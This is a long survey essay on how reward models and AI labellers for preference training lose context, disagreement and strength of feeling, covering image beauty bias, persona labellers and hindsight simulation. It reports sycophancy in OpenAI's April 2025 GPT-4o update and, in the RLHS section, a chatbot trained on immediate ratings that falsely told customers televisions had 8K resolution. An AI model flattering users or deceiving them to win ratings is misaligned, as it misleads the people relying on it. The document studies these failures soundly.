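Developers of image generators more often use dedicated reward models, such as PickScore and HPSv3. These models score an image against its prompt and are trained mainly on people's choices between images. Because they are a form of human feedback, they provide a useful comparison when asking whether AI labels cause a narrow idea of beauty.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested prompts for deliberately unattractive images. They made the prompts by having a language model add faults such as poor lighting or clashing colours to 300 ordinary captions. For one prompt, which described a badly lit, noisy picture, HPSv3 gave a score of 0.17 to an image that matched the description and 11.56 to a conventionally attractive one that did not. The image generators often did not follow such prompts either.

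The image reward model HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while polished AI images can score 10 to 15. The comparison is rough because the score also depends on the prompt, but this reward seems very unlikely to lead a generator to produce anything like *The Scream*.

Guo and colleagues accept that pleasing images are a reasonable default, but they object to a reward that overrides what the user asked for. They trace part of the problem to how HPSv3's developers selected their data. Annotators had to match professional artists' choices 80% of the time, and the developers trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. Unusual tastes had little chance of passing this selection, which took place before any AI had learned to score images.

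### Attractive faces

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, found a similar problem in how people compare pictures of faces. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and rate how attractive each face was. All the faces were presented as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Between the two real photographs, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when they were asked only about image quality.

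This preference could change which image generator appears better. In a simulated contest based on the rankings, attractive AI faces finished about 124 rating points ahead of less attractive real ones. Under the rating system used in chess, that lead means winning about two comparisons in three. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points, though the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller.

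The researchers then edited 100 photographs to strengthen or weaken one facial feature at a time, such as heavy make-up or narrow eyes. Of the 40 features, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores from each of four reward models trained on human preferences, including PickScore and HPSv3, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.68. Generators that used such scores produced younger and more feminine faces, and sometimes failed to produce unattractive faces when prompted for them.

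Some of the narrowing can happen before reinforcement learning begins. Developers have used the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, another scoring model, to choose training images. The strictest published selection contains about 625,000 images scoring at least 6.5, compared with about 1.2 billion scoring at least 4.5. Mannering and colleagues report that *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), an audit of the predictor, found that the model gives images of women systematically higher scores than images of men and of LGBTQ+ people.

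How much people favour attractive faces appears to depend on the wording of the question. They favoured them less when Mannering and colleagues asked about image quality than when they asked about aesthetic preference. ImageReward, whose annotators were told to judge accuracy to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, also correlated least with attractiveness of the five reward models (0.30). A developer could ask an AI labeller the narrower question about image quality, but a labeller that had learned to predict people's answers might reproduce their remaining bias.

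## Context, and the experience of a whole conversation

A labeller that reads only a preference pair misses much of what makes a conversation useful or pleasant. The pair usually leaves out who is asking, why, and what that person said in earlier conversations. It also can't show how tiresome a tone becomes over twenty replies, or what happened after the person took the advice. Hired annotators usually lack this information too, so much of the loss occurs whether a person or an AI supplies the label.

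### When the better answer depends on who is asking

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected an AI model's answer to a question about how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The model advised eating a bit less and moving more, weighing yourself once or twice a week, measuring your waist every two weeks, and cutting 150 to 200 calories a day if nothing changed. Another answer could give no numbers, ask what prompted the question, and suggest talking to a doctor first.

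The detailed plan is better for most adults. But one profile in the study describes a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia and whose time online worsens her worries about her body. The vaguer answer is better for her because tracking weight and calories could trigger a relapse. The plan tells people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only at the end.

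Kempermann and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 score the safety of such answers from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a person with a specific profile written by people with professional experience in health or finance. For highly vulnerable people, the average score fell from 5 to 3. Part of that drop may come from the scoring instructions, which let o3 take off a point for highly vulnerable users. No experts checked the scores either, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the anorexia case doesn't depend on it.

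Telling the answering model more about the person helped only partly. When the question included five facts about a highly vulnerable person, the score rose to almost 4, still about a point below the score for a generic user.

### Giving the labeller more context

Questions that need context are common. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) sampled 3,580 prompts from five datasets for testing language models. GPT-4o classed 76% as open to several detailed answers, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information, with some prompts in more than one group.

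The researchers then invented follow-up questions and answers to add context to 1,881 of the prompts. Someone who asks whether coffee is good for you, for example, might say that they have high blood pressure. People and AI labellers compared the same responses with and without this context. The context raised agreement among AI labellers by 8 to 11 percentage points, to between 75% and 81%. Among people, agreement rose by 3 to 5 points, to between 71% and 75%, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

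These figures show how often evaluators sided with the majority of their own group, not how often AI labellers agreed with people. In one comparison, both groups favoured Gemini 1.5 Flash over GPT-4o when they had no context. Given context, the AI labellers favoured GPT-4o by 54% to 46%, while people still favoured Gemini by 51% to 41%, though they judged only 100 prompts. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that AI labellers check each stated requirement and choose a winner based on small differences, whereas people are more willing to call a tie. Some of the extra agreement among AI labellers may therefore come from working through the same checklist, much as shared headings raised agreement in Song and colleagues' test of writing.

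Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, built pairs of responses in which the better one depends only on the context. One prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The response about vitamins and the history of the topping is better for a student in a nutrition class, while the one about sales is better for a student entering a business competition.

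Without context, labellers were right about half the time, as expected. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, was right 90% of the time when the researchers told it which feature mattered, but only 75% of the time when they described the student's situation instead. In a small check, people scored 97% and 95%, respectively. So GPT-4 Turbo could apply a stated criterion but was much worse at inferring the criterion from a situation. A much smaller reward model trained on similar pairs reached 96% on the situations, which shows that this skill can be trained.

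Pitis and colleagues also derived a limit on a labeller's error that separates these two abilities:

|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

Here c is the asker's real situation and ĉ is the situation the labeller assumes. Δ is how much better one response is than the other, and a hat over it marks the labeller's estimate. The first term on the right is the error the labeller would make even if it were given the real situation. The last term is the effect of assuming the wrong one. A labeller could accurately judge what a teenager recovering from anorexia needs and still choose the diet plan because it assumes the asker is a healthy adult.

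Giving the labeller every asker's situation doesn't fix the problem if the reward model trained on its labels isn't given those situations too. Suppose the diet plan is better than the vaguer answer by 1 point for 95 people in 100, and worse by 30 points for the other five. The labels favour the plan 95 to 5, which gives it a reward about 2.9 higher under the Bradley-Terry model. But compared with the vaguer answer, the plan does 95 points of good and 150 points of harm across the hundred people. The labels record which answer is better for each person but not by how much. If the reward model and the policy are also given the situation, the policy can learn to give different answers to different people.

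Labellers don't always use the context they are given. Pitis and colleagues told labellers that they wanted examples of bad responses and that poor responses should get higher ratings. In 39% of pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between chatbot answers, GPT-4 Turbo still favoured the response people had originally preferred.

A labeller may also fail to find the relevant fact in a long profile. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave models about 200 statements of a simulated person's values and four descriptions of the style that person preferred. The best model picked the right response about 75% of the time, compared with 42% without the profile and more than 99% with only the relevant facts. The 99% is partly a result of selection, because the study kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly from those facts. But selection doesn't explain why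 accuracy fell so much on the same pairs of responses when irrelevant facts were added. When a person's values favoured one response and their preferred style favoured the other, the models tended to choose the one that matched the style.

Results with real people's ratings are mixed. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that scores from labellers such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correlated at only about 0.3 with people's ratings of personalised answers. Reward models trained on human ratings did no better, and the people agreed only moderately with each other. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), however, an older and smaller labeller, given a rubric listing what the particular user wanted, matched annotators' preferences on 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. The pairs were also easy, since annotators gave the better responses an average of 0.97 out of 1 and the worse ones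 0.12. Still, the difference between the two papers' results fits the pineapple results, in which a labeller did much better with a stated criterion than with a description of the person.

### Tone over many turns

A compliment on a good question is pleasant once but tiresome by the twentieth reply. Someone comparing two versions of each reply separately might prefer the one with the compliment every time, and the policy would learn to open every reply with one. Training on longer conversations doesn't necessarily prevent this. *MUSIC* (2025) notes that in existing conversation datasets, the two versions of a conversation often differ only in the final turn, so the labels provide little information about how a conversation develops.

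People could rate whole conversations instead, but such a rating can't show which reply satisfied or annoyed them, as *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) points out. If a person gives a low score to a conversation with twenty replies, training may discourage the good replies along with the one that spoiled the conversation.

Reward models can do worse when they score replies without the preceding conversation. *Echo-N1* (2025) describes one that judged how human a reply sounded from the reply alone. It did reasonably well when tested on its own, but the policy trained on it learned to sound natural while ignoring logical consistency. A reward model that also saw the conversation balanced the two better.

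### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. The new version's manner had passed OpenAI's tests but went wrong in use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

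By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The update had done well in most checks before release. Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. OpenAI had also tried it on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Those users seemed to like it.

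OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the release tests measured. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back a model with good results. It released the model, and later called this "the wrong call".

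Several changes in training may have contributed, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. It has not said how much each change contributed.

This episode is evidence against ratings given in the moment, whether a person or an AI gives them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The episode doesn't show that AI labels are worse than human ones, because the thumbs-up ratings came from the people who had asked the questions, and they knew far more about their own situations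 than any annotator could.

*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the researcher John Schulman's view that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response. This suggests a trade-off, because that person knows the context better than a stranger would but is also easier to flatter. An AI labeller with a good description of the person might understand the context and still resist flattery. But if it is told to predict what the person will immediately like, it will favour flattery too.

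Lambert also attributes the decision to release the model to researchers' habit of trusting what they can measure. Testers had noticed something in extended use that the scores did not show. OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy and to blocking a release on the basis of such impressions, even when A/B tests look good. Lambert also suggests that the withdrawn model may have been a better assistant in most conversations and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, its good average ratings, like the 95 labels in favour of the diet plan, could have been accurate and still hidden serious harm.

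### Judging advice after its consequences

OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but that takes time to measure. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried simulating the consequences of advice before asking for a rating.

In their main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. The customer might need a television with 8K resolution, but can learn about the televisions' features only by asking the chatbot. A language model plays the customer, talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy. The labeller compares two such conversations only after the simulation has revealed whether the purchase meets the customer's needs. The researchers also trained a comparison chatbot on preferences collected before the outcome was known. They call these preferences human feedback, but an AI model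 supplied the labels for both chatbots.

The researchers also measured how well each purchase served the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so overpaying lowered the score. As training on immediate ratings continued, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight told the truth.

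The researchers then tested both chatbots with 200 people, who played the customer in ten scenarios.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the purchase served the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

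People rated the two chatbots almost equally right after the conversation. A developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

Hindsight helps because a chatbot can change what a customer expects from a television, but not what the television can do. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, because the errors don't depend on what the chatbot said and so give the chatbot no reason to mislead. That removes one incentive to deceive, but a wrong simulation can still reward bad advice.

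Shopping is also an easy case because the simulation has a list of each product's features. If someone asks how to make up with a friend, the simulation has to predict the friend's reaction without such a list. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complex situations will need simulations that adapt to them. They didn't test matters of taste. For stories, a similar method might involve asking readers the next day whether they were glad to have read one.

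### Learning from what users say next

Real users often react to an answer in their next message, and they know why they asked. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o sorted the users' messages into types. About 27% refined the request or gave feedback on the answer, such as asking for more details, and another 5% repeated the request. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. The rest were first requests or new ones. Satisfied users therefore rarely say so, and a model that learns from these messages will learn far more from requests for changes than from praise.

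The researchers, most of them at Meta, turned the conversations into preference pairs in two ways. When a user gave feedback, a model rewrote its answer accordingly, and the rewrite became the preferred response. For requests without feedback, the model wrote 64 answers, and a reward model used a summary of the user's earlier conversations to pick the best and worst. Pitis and colleagues found some support for using a person's history like this. With a profile inferred from 32 of a simulated person's choices, their reward model predicted 76% of the person's other choices, compared with 80% with the full profile and 53% with no profile.

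Jin and colleagues had o3 compare the trained models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones, taking each user's history into account. The starting model won 32.5% of these comparisons. Training on rewrites raised this to 52.0%, and training with the user summaries to 51.3%. But training with a reward model that had no information about the users raised it to 47.9%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on information about the user. The summaries made more difference when o3 judged only how well an answer suited the user, raising the win rate from 52.7% to 61.0%.

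Ten people also compared answers and preferred the trained models' answers to the starting model's 73% to 74% of the time. They were recruits, not the original users, so they too were judging on someone else's behalf.

Learning from users still required AI judgment, because reward models largely determined which complaints were used for training. The researchers filtered the data this way because some complaints were harmful or contradicted the user's earlier requests. For example, they discarded any rewrite that scored lower than the original answer. Training on rewrites raised the win rate by 23.4 points with filtering, but by only 2.5 points without it.

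### Signals people give without choosing to

People also react in ways they don't put into words. Eye trackers can record how long a reader looks at each word and when they reread. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, added this kind of data to reward models. With the best-performing features, one model's accuracy in predicting human preferences rose from 65.9% to 70.2% on one dataset and from 54.7% to 62.3% on another.

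However, another model predicted these eye movements from the words of the responses alone, after learning from recordings of people reading other texts. The reward model therefore gained general information about how people read, but none about how any reader reacted to a particular answer. The researchers also didn't train a policy on these rewards, so it's unclear whether the extra accuracy would improve a model's writing.

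Recordings of real readers could show that someone skipped a paragraph, which a preference label would not. But the recordings would still need interpretation, since a person may reread a sentence out of enjoyment or confusion. Data on how people use a model is similarly ambiguous, and OpenAI was already looking at such data when it tested the GPT-4o update.

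## When people disagree with one another

Two people with all the context they need can read the same two answers and still prefer different ones. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on personal taste. Annotators disagreed about which was better, and neither side seems to have made a mistake.

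If one annotator misses an invented fact, a majority vote can correct the mistake. But an annotator's preference for short answers is part of their judgment rather than a mistake to be corrected.

### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual choices behind two datasets that had been released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, where four people compared each pair of responses, annotators preferred opposite responses in about 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, which had three to five annotators per pair, they did so in 24%. These figures leave out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then classified the causes of disagreement, allowing several per pair.

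| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Only the disagreements in the last row look much like annotator error, and even there two people may have noticed the same mistake and disagreed about how much it mattered. The shares are rough, because the researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the same 50 pairs from each dataset. Still, errors would have to be at least twice as common as estimated to account for half of the disagreements. Asking the same annotators again would be a cleaner test, since they should rarely repeat a slip but will usually repeat a choice based on taste.

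### What a confident labeller does to a 60–40 split

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. If many people label the pair, the reward gap that best fits their choices is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. An AI labeller that gives A a probability of 95% implies a gap of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. The labeller's agreement rate is as high as it can be, because it picked the majority's answer, but its reward gap is about seven times too large.

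The trained policy's odds of writing A instead of B are exp(gap/τ), where τ is the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

| Source of the labels | Reward gap | Share of A when τ = 1 | Share of A when τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 60% of whom prefer A | 0.41 | 60% | 98.3% |
| AI labeller, 95% sure of A | 2.94 | 95% | all but about 1 in 6 trillion |

With the heavier penalty, human labels preserve the split, but AI labels reduce B from 40% to 5%. With the lighter penalty, B nearly disappears with either set of labels.

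Raising the penalty doesn't correct overconfident labels. With τ at about 7.3, the AI labels would produce A 60% of the time, as people's choices suggest. But if the labeller is also 95% sure about pairs on which 95% of people agree, the policy will give the better answer to those only 60% of the time. Constitutional AI kept its labels for harm between 40% and 60%, which has the same drawback. This cap limits the gap to 0.41, which is right for this pair but much too small for a pair on which nearly everyone agrees. To reflect the difference between the two kinds of pair, the labeller would have to be less sure when people are divided.

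### How preference learning loses strength of feeling

Even labels in the right proportions don't record how much each person cares, as the diet plan showed. Suppose the 60% who prefer A would each gain 1 point from getting it instead of B, while the other 40% would each gain 10 points from getting B instead of A. A wins the comparisons by 60 to 40 and receives the higher reward, but giving everyone A produces an average gain of 0.6 points, while giving everyone B produces 4.

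Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns in such cases. They call anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model can't see "hidden context", which includes the identity of the person choosing. They proved that ordinary preference learning then ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other responses:

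Borda count of a = average, over every other response b, of P(a preferred to b)

The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern of scores.

With only two responses, the Borda count follows the majority, but with three it can overrule the majority. Suppose 60% of readers prefer a pun to a deadpan joke, and the other 40% prefer the deadpan joke. The third response is a clumsier version of the deadpan joke, which everyone finds worse than the original. The readers who like puns rank it last, and the others still prefer it to the pun. The pun beats each rival 60% of the time, so its count is 0.6. The original deadpan joke beats the pun 40% of the time and the clumsy version every time, so its count is 0.7. It therefore gets the highest reward, even though nobody has changed their opinion of the two original jokes.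 In training, the policy usually writes the responses, so the kinds of responses it tends to write can affect which readers' preference is rewarded most.

Under the Borda count, people can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the readers who like puns claimed to prefer the clumsy joke to the good one, the good joke's count would fall to 0.4 and the pun would win again. An AI labeller that only predicts preferences doesn't misreport them to change the outcome, though the people whose choices it learned from might have reason to.

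No analysis of the comparisons can fully recover how strongly people feel. The 40% would make the same choices if they stood to gain 100 points from B instead of 10. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank responses by their average benefit, even with unlimited data. This holds whether people or AI make the comparisons.

The loss isn't always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that when the hidden differences act like random noise with the same spread for every response, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. Ordinary mistakes may therefore do little damage in a large dataset. Disagreements that favour particular responses, as differences in taste do, cause the problem.

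Numerical ratings could preserve some of the missing information. A model that fits people's ratings by least squares learns the average rating, so a strong dislike counts for more than a weak one. But people use rating scales differently, and an AI labeller's single grade of 7 doesn't show whether a minority would have given a 1. Another problem is that an average gives the most influence to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

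Another remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the data didn't label which was which. They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. This fell to 13% with a model that predicted a range, when the researchers ranked answers by the bottom of that range. That model's accuracy on helpfulness was only two percentage points lower than the ordinary model's.

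That caution makes sense when one of the competing views concerns harm. But ranking jokes by the bottom of the range would favour jokes nobody minds over jokes some people love. A developer could instead use the predicted range to find pairs of responses that people disagree about and treat them separately. Zhang and colleagues built a reward model to do this. It matched individual choices in MultiPref 66% of the time, the same as an ordinary reward model. It was somewhat better than chance at identifying the pairs that divided people, while the ordinary model was slightly worse than chance. But both methods learned the range from many people's choices, and a single AI labeller doesn't automatically supply that variety.

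### Whether AI labellers notice that people will disagree

An AI labeller would preserve more of the disagreement between people if it called a tie, or gave a less confident label, when they were divided. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a standard set of instructions for comparing chatbot answers. In MultiPref, the labeller named a winner on 73.8% of the pairs that divided people and 73.1% of the pairs on which they agreed. In HelpSteer2, it named a winner less often on divided pairs (57.3%) than on agreed ones (64.6%), but it still did so on 65.0% of the pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite answers.

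Picking a winner isn't always wrong when people disagree, since a majority may still prefer one response. The larger problem is that the labeller's choices tended to favour the same side. When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should answer a sensitive request or refuse, the labeller preferred the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. The researchers also used their reward model to find 50 especially divisive prompts in WildBench, a public benchmark. On 21 of them, one response complied and the other refused, and WildBench's AI labeller always preferred the one that complied. Training on such labels would teach a chatbot to favour complying where people disagree, even though nobody had decided that it should.

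Perhaps researchers should ask a labeller directly how people will split. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave language models the annotators' guidelines and asked what share of annotators would choose each label. The tasks covered hate speech, emotions in online posts, and people's preferences between chatbot responses in HelpSteer2. One measure was the average distance between the predicted and actual shares, so predicting 80% when the true figure was 60% counted as an error of 0.2.

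On 200 pairs of chatbot answers that had divided people, ordinary chat models had an average error of 0.27 when they answered at once and 0.20 when they reasoned step by step first. Both are worse than predicting an even split every time, which would have given an error of at most 0.17 because the researchers had chosen pairs on which at least a third of the annotators were in the minority. The models didn't know that the pairs had been chosen this way, but the test was meant to measure whether they could recognize such disagreement.

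Reasoning models, which are trained on problems with checkable answers, did worse on items that divided annotators than chat models built on the same base. Across 50 matched comparisons, the reasoning models did better in only 18%. Longer reasoning rarely helped. When the researchers read 40 cases in which DeepSeek's reasoning and chat models gave different predictions, the reasoning model usually treated all annotators as if they would follow the guidelines the same way, while the chat model took their different backgrounds into account. Training on problems with one right answer may lead a model to treat these items as if they had one too. The models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better.

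Ni and colleagues also trained two small models on people's labels, and their errors on the divided chatbot pairs were only 0.09 and 0.11. They take this as evidence for the value of human labels. The evidence supports that conclusion well for hate speech and emotions, but less well for chatbot preferences. On a random sample of HelpSteer2 pairs, the small models' predictions of how much people would disagree had almost no correlation with actual disagreement (0.00 and 0.02). The models had probably learned to predict a nearly even split for almost every pair, which looks accurate on a set that contains only divided pairs. Prompted models did a little better on the random sample, with average correlations of 0.10 to 0.18, but none came close to predicting which answers would divide people.

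How well a model predicts disagreement also depends on how the developer asks. Asking for the share of annotators who would choose each label worked much better than asking ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. Repeated sampling was better for predicting the majority's choice, so a developer who tunes a labeller for a high agreement rate could adopt the method that hides disagreement.

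Comparing several AI verdicts can help show where people are likely to disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders who had classified texts. In the studies where coders agreed fairly well overall, the models' agreement with one held-out coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on texts that divided people. Much of that fall is unavoidable when people split. But on the divisive texts, the models also disagreed with each other more, and small changes to the prompt changed most models' answers more often. A developer could therefore use several labellers, or several prompt wordings, to find response pairs worth showing to people.

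### Scoring answers when tastes differ

Open-ended requests are a harder test because several different answers can be equally good. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to requests such as writing a metaphor about time. They compared the average human ratings with scores from reward models and from AI labellers, including GPT-4o. The scores tracked the averages less well when raters disagreed strongly or when responses were of similar quality, and the same happened with comparisons between two responses.

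The researchers conclude that current methods assume a single idea of quality, which may be true, but the result is weaker evidence for it than it seems. When some people rate a response 1 and others rate it 5, the average ends up near the middle. The most disputed responses therefore tend to have similar averages, which by itself tends to lower a correlation. The most disputed groups were also small, ranging from 15 to 120 responses. Because the comparison used average ratings, it couldn't show whether a labeller would have predicted the spread of ratings.

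*Artificial Hivemind* is better known for its claim that different language models write much the same thing. According to Jiang and colleagues, the models' metaphors about time formed two main clusters, a river and a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute that description in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 such metaphors from 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of them, followed by many less common comparisons, such as a pickpocket or a glacier. They also point out that the original study had no human responses for comparison, so it can't show that models' responses are more alike than people's. Their criticism doesn't cover the results about ratings.

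In both accounts, one idea dominates, which limits what any labeller can do. If a policy wrote metaphors in these proportions, about two-thirds of pairs would contain two river metaphors. A reader who preferred the glacier metaphor would seldom get to choose it, even if the labels reproduced everyone's tastes perfectly.

### Labellers that answer as somebody else

If one labeller can't represent a divided population, a developer might have it imitate particular people, or answer as a member of each group in turn. The developer could then count the votes.

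He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested in *PERSONAJUDGE* whether an AI labeller could imitate individual people. They recruited 32 trained annotators, who compared chatbot responses for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and could also choose neither. Afterwards the annotators watched a replay of their own work and explained their choices aloud. The AI labeller then received up to eight of one person's earlier choices and predicted that person's verdict on new pairs.

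The method the researchers recommend, which used eight examples with the spoken explanations, raised accuracy from 48.2% to 58.1% for harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% for helpfulness. Examples from the annotator whose judgments were being predicted worked better than examples from someone else, so the labeller had learned something specific to that person. Records of what annotators clicked and how long they looked usually made the predictions worse.

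The gains were much less impressive on the pairs that mattered most, the roughly one-fifth where the person had departed from the consensus. Across all the versions tested, the labeller predicted those choices correctly 36% to 37% of the time, while guessing among the three options would be right a third of the time. Its overall accuracy did not differ significantly on either task from that of a rule that always predicted the person's most common verdict. Eight examples may be too few, since a model could learn a person's taste in photographs from a few hundred ratings, but accuracy here stopped improving after about four. The study also used models from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody judged the same pair twice, so the results can't show how predictable these people were.

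Imitating groups has different problems. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested four language models by telling them to answer as Americans with one of 16 identities, based on race, gender, age or disability. It compared their answers with those of 3,200 people, some of whom answered as themselves while others imitated a group they didn't belong to.

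On several questions, the models' answers were more like an outsider's imitation of a group than like answers from its members. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border. The researchers suggest that text naming a group often comes from people outside it, while members rarely state their identity when they write. Prompting the models with a name common in a group instead of the group's label made the answers for Black men and women more like those of actual members.

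The models also gave a narrower range of answers than the groups' members did. When the researchers sorted the answers to each question into five categories, 100 responses from GPT-4 tended to cover only three. Raising the randomness setting didn't solve this, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's. Wang and colleagues attribute this narrower range to training that rewards a model for producing the most likely text.

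An overall total can hide the flattening of disagreement within groups. Suppose a population has two groups of equal size. In one, 60% prefer A, and in the other, 60% prefer B. If an AI labeller always gives each group's typical answer, its labels will show the first group unanimously preferring A and the second unanimously preferring B. The overall split is still correct at 50–50, but two mixed groups now appear completely opposed. A policy trained separately for each group would then no longer give 40% of that group's members the answer they prefer.

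The evidence comes from 2023 models and was weakest for labelling tasks. When the models judged whether a message was toxic, for example, identity made little difference and they didn't sound like outsiders. But the problem persists. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes a method that selects invented characters to match the mix of personalities in a worldwide sample. The resulting mix was about 32% closer to the sample than that of the best earlier set of characters, but the method didn't correct how the model portrayed each group or restore the variety within it.

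Making each character more convincing may not help either. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) cites research in which the models that stayed closest to their assigned characters produced the most polarised populations. It attributes the flattening to treating identity as fixed, when people behave differently in different situations. Someone may want a blunt answer at work and a gentle one at home, and a labeller told only that person's age and politics cannot reproduce the change.

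### Whether a forecast could replace asking people

If a future AI labeller could predict exactly what share of a population would prefer each response, developers who only wanted evidence of people's views could stop asking them. They might still need to ask if they wanted a decision with authority. Coyne thinks evidence of a community's standards is enough to settle whether repeating a swear word from a popular song is offensive, because the answer depends on those standards. An accurate forecast would supply that evidence. But Coyne thinks the public should have binding input on political controversies, such as whether a model should state who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer.

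A forecast might still have some claim to authority. Coyne would give authority to a representative group, but most of the public don't choose its members or even know who they are. If a hundred people can decide for everyone because they resemble the public, a forecast that resembles the public more closely seems to have at least as good a claim. It could also reflect the views of people who have no time to take part, and apply them to millions of responses, more than any panel could read.

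The opposing answer is that AI judgments shouldn't replace people's just because they resemble them, since being able to predict people's votes doesn't give a system the right to vote for them. Members of a panel can object to the options, change their minds after hearing from each other, or refuse to decide, and a forecast gives them no chance to do any of this. Wang and colleagues distinguish whether AI can replace people from whether it should, and think the second question would remain even if the technical problems were solved. They cite a warning that when predictions are easy to get, letting people decide for themselves will seem burdensome. They also point to a long history of outsiders speaking for disabled people. For instance, carers and relatives of autistic people have often pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people themselves wanted accommodations and less stigma.

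The two answers come closest if the public itself authorises the forecast. A representative panel could adopt a forecasting method for minor decisions, check it against fresh votes, and keep the power to overrule it. Coyne describes a related arrangement called Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside group, chosen to be representative, selects the principles and an AI labeller applies them. The authority in such an arrangement comes from the people who adopted the method and can withdraw it. They have good reason to trust an accurate forecast, but its accuracy doesn't give a developer the right to use it without asking them.

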